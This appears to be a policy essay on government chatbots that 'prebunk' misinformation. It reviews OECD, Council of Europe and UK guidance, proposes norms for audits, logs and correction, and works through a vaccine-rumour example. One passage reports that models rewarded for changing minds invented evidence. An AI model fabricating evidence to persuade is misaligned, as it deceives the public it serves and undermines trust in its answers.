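The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Public Communication Responses to Mis- and Disinformation* (2022) includes prebunking as a form of prevention. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, based its nine principles on what governments had already tried. It wants officials to keep public communication separate from party politics, make clear who wrote each message and admit uncertainty. The document mentions AI mainly as a tool for monitoring online posts.

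In the OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024), member governments acknowledged that governments themselves do harm when they create or amplify disinformation. They called for clear mandates for the offices that respond to disinformation, and for checks on those offices. They also want officials to know when they must identify content as AI-generated, though a correctly labelled warning can still be one-sided.

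The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on countering the spread of online mis- and disinformation* (2024) comes closest to covering a prebunking assistant. The Council, a human rights organisation, encourages states and companies to develop AI systems that help people verify information, and wants users to be free to choose among them. It also wants fact-checkers to select their own topics and publish reports on the quality of their work. The note does not address who should write an AI system's instructions or decide which warnings it volunteers. The Council's *Resisting Disinformation* (2026) adds that governments should evaluate their policies before and after introducing them. Its advice on national strategies treats AI mainly as a source of threats such as deepfakes.

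The Government Communication Service's *RESIST 2* (2021) gave British officials five steps called PROVE: prebunk, reliably inform, offer balance, verify the quality of the evidence and explain uncertainty. The steps were meant to inform people without trying to persuade them. But *RESIST 2* also suggested that a special adviser, a minister's political appointee, should give final approval to content, and it counted protecting the government's "brands" as a reason to respond.

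*RESIST 3* (Pamment, 2025) revises the toolkit, leaves out PROVE, and no longer mentions prebunking by name. It tells officials not to treat opinions as misinformation or act as the "arbiter of truth", but allows them to respond to a false claim because it harms their department's reputation. It treats AI as a threat and a monitoring tool, and gives no rules for assistants that address the public. Its suggested measures of success include trust in official sources, but not whether people still believe true reports that embarrass the government.

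In 2026 the EU-funded project IMMUNE 2 INFODEMIC 2 recommended adding prebunking to EU guidelines for teachers. It discussed AI as something that makes disinformation worse and did not consider using AI to deliver prebunks.

### Twelve possible norms

A government that wanted to run a prebunking assistant would therefore need further rules. The table lists twelve proposed rules, based on the published guidance, the trials of prebunking and governments' past mistakes.

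| Norm | Failure it prevents | How outsiders can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunk only factual claims that published evidence refutes | Officials treat criticism or early true reports as misinformation | Experts try to reach the same verdict from the published evidence | Silence about claims that are probably false |
| Let people independent of ministers choose the claims | Ministers use the assistant against critics | Appointment rules, minutes and a list of ministers' requests | Slower decisions |
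| Apply the same standard to falsehoods that help the government | Accurate but one-sided warnings | Reviewers judge rumours with the parties' names swapped | Embarrassed ministers |
| Name the sponsor and its purpose | Persuasion that looks like neutral advice | Test accounts and forwarded messages | Less influence on people who distrust the government |
| Teach techniques before refuting claims | The government judges every dispute | A count of each kind of message | Weaker protection against a particular rumour |
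| Never choose warnings by political profile | Each party's voters hear a different story | Matched test accounts with different political signals | Some people see warnings they don't need |
| Never reward belief change | Officials turn an adviser into a persuader | Auditors read training goals, test records and staff targets | Less persuasive messages |
| Test with true items before and during use | General scepticism | Published results for true and false items | Money and delay |
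| Publish a log and admit outside auditors | Errors and omissions that only users see | Auditors compare the log with real answers | Staff time, and publicity for rumours |
| Correct everyone who received a wrong warning | People go on dismissing true reports | Test accounts that received the warning | Embarrassment, and a system for reaching past users |
| Set expiry dates and election-period limits | Outdated warnings, and help for the governing party | Test questions after each deadline | Some rumours go unanswered |
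| Let users turn warnings off | Citizens must accept persuasion to get a service | A comparison of the service with warnings on and off | People who believe rumours may opt out |

### Choosing the claims

The evidence standard would exclude opinions and forecasts, such as the Malaysian story that a minister was about to leave his party. Claims that mix fact with judgement are harder to classify. In a sample report in the British toolkit, the claim "Vaccine developed too quickly to be properly tested" counts as misleading because the vaccine went through standard tests, but whether those tests were long enough is partly a matter of opinion. An assistant could describe the tests to anyone who asked but should not warn people against the criticism.

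Pamment has officials grade their confidence as low, medium or high, and defines high confidence as having enough evidence for a reasonable conclusion. That standard is too weak for a public warning, since reasonable conclusions are often wrong. The agency should also have to publish its evidence, what that evidence cannot rule out, and what new finding would make it withdraw the warning.

Some true warnings would fail this standard. American and British officials could not publish the intelligence behind many of their statements about Ukraine. They could still make such statements at a press conference, where journalists can question them about the evidence. An assistant given only the conclusion cannot answer those questions.

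Parliament could appoint a panel, for fixed terms and with the opposition's support, to choose the claims instead of ministers. France has a partial model. According to the OECD, an ethics committee with outside members assesses the work of the French office that tracks foreign interference online. A panel would give power to unelected people, but only over the warnings that the assistant volunteers. Ministers could still say what they liked in their own speeches, and parliament could change the panel's remit.

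The panel would also have to consider falsehoods that help the government, such as a minister's inflated claim about waiting times. It need not issue equal numbers of warnings about each side, but it should use the same threshold for both. An auditor could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same 40 rumours, with the parties' names swapped for one group. If reviewers would warn about 30 rumours when they hurt the government but only 18 when they seem to hurt the opposition, the threshold probably depends on who benefits. Some governments will never let their assistant contradict a minister, and they should keep it away from political subjects.

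### What users see and can refuse

Every warning should name the public body behind it and state its aim, and the name should stay attached when people forward the text. In the experiment by Bruns and colleagues, naming the European Commission made no significant difference overall. Officials may still fear that being named will reduce their influence, and some people at the workshops run by IMMUNE 2 INFODEMIC 2 did at first suspect the organisers of selling "European propaganda". Critics can also object that labels did little to protect users of the shopping chatbot. Naming the sponsor is useful mainly because it tells journalists and opponents whom to hold responsible.

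If the assistant taught people to recognise manipulation techniques before addressing specific claims, the government would have to judge fewer disputes. But a parent who asks whether a vaccine is contaminated needs test results, and a lesson on scaremongering could make that parent doubt honest reports too. The assistant should therefore teach techniques first only in messages it sends unprompted, when no particular rumour is urgent. Each lesson should mention that a frightening message can be true and include some examples from the government's own publicity.

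The assistant should not show a warning only to people it takes for opposition voters, even if the rumour spreads mostly among them, because it can show the same warning to anyone who raises the subject. The warnings would probably lose little persuasive power, since personal details made the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested only slightly more persuasive. The assistant can still use simpler words or another language for some users without choosing its warnings by their politics, and it can tell people in one district that their clinic has received a faulty batch. Auditors would also have to look for indirect targeting, since a list of postcodes can stand in for party support.

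People often have no alternative to a government service, so they should be able to turn off prebunking warnings and still book an appointment. Those who most need the warnings may be the first to refuse them, but forcing warnings on them might achieve little, since many people assigned to the election chatbot barely used it. The agency should still send a recall notice for a vaccine someone has already had, whatever their settings, because it concerns that person's safety.

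### Measuring judgement instead of agreement

An agency will be tempted to pick the wording that changes the most minds. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models almost entirely for changing minds, the models invented evidence. The ban on optimizing for persuasion should cover model training, tests of alternative wordings and the targets managers set for staff.

Health officials who argue that persuasion saves lives in an epidemic can still run an open vaccination campaign on posters and television. The Government Communication Service itself made this distinction in 2021, when it allowed awareness campaigns to "nudge, advocate, influence, and persuade" but wanted prebunks only to inform.

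Trials should include true reports that reflect badly on the government, and should continue after the launch because both rumours and models change. If 20% of people normally doubt a true report, an agency that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% would need about 1,100 answers from people who had seen the prebunk and 1,100 from people who had not. If 1% of users answer a follow-up question, the agency would have to ask about 220,000 of them. It might reach that many in a day through a popular national assistant, but with a smaller one it would have to pay a survey company.

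Withholding a warning from a control group may seem wrong if the rumour is dangerous. The agency can limit the harm if it delays the warning by only a few hours and gives the facts to anyone in the group who asks.

### Keeping records and correcting mistakes

Before Australia's 2022 election, its electoral commission published a register of false claims about the voting process and what it had done about each. A prebunking assistant would need a fuller log that includes the assistant's instructions and, for every prebunk, the text, the evidence, who approved it and how many people saw it. The log should also list the rumours the panel decided not to warn about, and why. Publishing an entry could spread a rumour that few people have heard, so the agency might hold it back for two weeks, provided that auditors could see it immediately.

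A model can word the same warning differently each time, so auditors would also have to question the assistant themselves and read samples of real conversations with the names removed. Even if auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen warnings and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. Over a million conversations with one warning each, almost 1,000 warnings could still be wrong.

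The agency can correct a wrong warning for everyone who received it without keeping a list of who asked the government about what. Such a list could do more harm than the error. Instead, the agency can number each prebunk, and the user's device can store the number and check the public log for corrections, so the agency never learns who saw which warning. A correction should give the right facts and ask people to look again at any report they dismissed because of the warning.

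Each prebunk should lapse after about a month unless the panel renews it on current evidence. Otherwise the assistant might keep discrediting reports after the facts have changed. Some rumours will still be circulating when their prebunks lapse, but renewal takes little work if the evidence still holds.

The assistant should face tighter limits before an election. In the last six weeks, for example, it might volunteer only facts about how to vote, supplied by an electoral body independent of the government. OECD member governments also single out false information about when, where and how to vote as something to counter. This rule would leave journalists, fact-checkers and the candidates to answer any false accusation against a candidate, even one planted by a foreign state, as the video in Texas probably was. That is a real loss, but letting a governing party decide which accusations voters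 should discount might do more damage than most rumours.

### One prebunk from rumour to correction

Suppose the health agency applies these norms to the rumour about contaminated vaccine. Its staff find posts on a small forum with a photograph of a cloudy vial, claiming that a batch is contaminated, that officials are hiding this and that the vaccination programme is a mistake. Only the contamination claim might qualify for prebunking, because the claim about the programme is an opinion and the agency cannot prove that no official is hiding anything.

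The agency has tested 300 of the batch's 60,000 vials and found no contamination, but up to 1% of the vials, or 600, could still be contaminated. The panel therefore rejects the sentence "The vaccine is not contaminated" and approves a narrower statement about the tests. The panel also finds a post that helps the agency by falsely claiming that the vaccine prevents every infection, when it prevents about 70%, and orders a prebunk of that claim too.

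On Tuesday, staff draft the text with a language model and test it through a survey company. The first draft warns that people will try to frighten parents. It lowers belief in the rumour, but 27% of its readers doubt a true report of an earlier vaccine recall, compared with 20% of the control group. Staff replace the line about frightening parents with a sentence on what to report. In a second test, 21% of readers doubt the recall, and the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance.

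On Wednesday the agency records the prebunk in the log, with its evidence and an expiry date 30 days away. People who ask the assistant about the vaccine now see this message:

> This message is from the health agency, which wants more people to get vaccinated. You may see posts claiming that batch 41 is contaminated, with a photo of a cloudy vial. This vaccine is normally cloudy. We tested 300 of the 60,000 vials and found no contamination. A few bad vials are still possible, so please report any with lumps or a broken seal. You can read our results or turn these warnings off.

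By the Friday of the following week, 180,000 people have seen the prebunk. That morning a nurse tells the assistant that several vials at one clinic contain lumps. The assistant forwards the report to the safety team and explains how to contact the panel. The agency suspends the prebunk within the hour because it had listed such reports in the log as grounds for suspension. The clinic stops using the batch and contacts its patients. Over the weekend, tests show that broken seals have let bacteria into one box of 200 vials.

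The message had allowed for a few bad vials, but many readers will remember only that the rumour was false. On Monday the agency issues a correction, naming the clinic and asking people to reconsider any report of contamination they dismissed. If 60% of the 180,000 have notifications switched on, 108,000 receive it immediately. If half of the others open the assistant within a month, another 36,000 see it. The remaining 36,000 don't see it in that time, so the agency also gives the correction to the press. The agency keeps both versions in the log, with the reason for the change.

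### Whether the safeguards are too slow

The agency in this example needed two days to issue a warning, and many rumours spread faster than that. After a teenager stabbed children in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims about the attacker circulated online, and one post reached almost 4 million users. Pamment reports that there was unrest in ten British cities within five days.

An issue-based prebunk could hardly have been ready, because nobody knew what the false claim would be. Once a rumour is spreading, officials can debunk it or say what they know so far. The Government Communication Service calls the latter a holding statement, which acknowledges the issue and promises more information. An assistant could tell people within minutes that the police had not yet confirmed who the attacker was, and when they expected to say more. This would not need the panel's approval, because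 it does not call any claim false.

Officials can also do much of the slow work early. Some British departments have their experts clear statements several days before an event is likely to make the news. Before the 2024 general election, officials agreed on what would trigger a joint response. A panel could approve evidence and wording for predictable rumours, such as those that accompany most vaccination campaigns, and staff could test both before they were needed.

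If lives were in immediate danger, one panel member on call could approve a warning for 24 hours. The agency would have to publish how often it used this exception, which could otherwise become routine. For a rumour that people should drink disinfectant, approval would take minutes because the evidence already exists. Where the evidence doesn't yet exist, a delay protects people from a mistaken official warning but lets some false rumours spread further.

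### Who should run the assistant

Instead of running the assistant itself, a government could pay an independent body to do so, or only publish data that any assistant may use.

| | Government runs it | Government funds an independent body | Government only publishes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the warnings | Officials or an appointed panel | The body's own editors | The developer of each assistant |
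| Access to official facts | Direct | Depends on agencies' cooperation | The same for every developer |
| Main danger | Warnings serve the governing party | Ministers cut the money or appoint allies | Developers ignore or misuse the data |
| Reaching people after a wrong warning | Possible for most users | Possible for most users | Depends on each company |

The Council of Europe recommends that independent bodies distribute public and private money for fact-checking, using criteria set in advance. If a prebunking assistant were funded the same way, a minister could not easily punish its operator for a particular warning, especially if the funding lasted several years. An operator independent of government could still be inaccurate or unfair, so it would need the same trials, log and audits. It could also suffer from its funder's reputation, as the American prebunking games did.

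Publishing data requires less public trust than running an assistant. OECD member governments already recommend making official data easier to obtain and verify. The health agency could publish its results for every batch in a form any assistant can read, with the number of vials tested, the date and any later correction. That would fill the kind of information gap that led chatbots to repeat the false accusation in Texas, and people could compare answers from assistants with different owners. The government should not force companies to use the data in a set way. The Council of Europe similarly advises states not to oblige platforms to carry particular content.

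This arrangement's weakness is that nobody has to warn anyone. A company might ignore the data or keep giving an old answer after the agency has corrected it. The agency could also mislead people by leaving out awkward results, so outside auditors should check what it withholds.

Publishing data is still the best starting point, because it does not require a government to decide which rumours people should resist. An independent body is better suited than a government to respond to claims about elections and the government's own record. A government-run assistant is easiest to justify on narrow safety questions, when an agency holds the facts and delay could injure people. The vaccine rumour only partly fits that description, because the agency is also defending its own work, so an outside panel would have to approve the warning.

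### The case against governments doing this at all

Some critics would reject even a carefully limited government assistant. Its norms are voluntary, so a later minister could drop them and keep an audience that had learned to trust the assistant under better rules. A panel and a public log could also make a one-sided assistant look respectable. The known benefit is also modest, since no trial has yet shown that a prebunking chatbot improves discernment.

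The arguments for a government-run prebunking assistant are good reasons to publish facts and answer questions, but weaker reasons to volunteer warnings about claims people have not yet heard, which is what prebunking adds. Defenders can point out that governments already warn the public about epidemics and floods, and that people will ask some assistant their questions whatever the government does. If officials stay silent, the answers may come from whoever published first.

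The critics are therefore right about claims that concern political parties, candidates or the government's own conduct. Their case is weaker when a false claim could quickly injure people and outsiders can check the evidence that it is false. A government that refused to warn people in that situation would protect itself from suspicion by leaving them in danger.

Even then, the norms work only if somebody outside the government can enforce them or expose a breach. OECD member governments accept that policies of this kind are meaningful only in democracies that uphold human rights. A government should not build such an assistant where auditors cannot publish their findings and judges cannot rule against a minister. Elsewhere, parliament could write the norms into law and make the assistant's authority to volunteer warnings lapse every two years unless members voted to renew it. A majority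 could still remove the safeguards, but it would have to do so in public.
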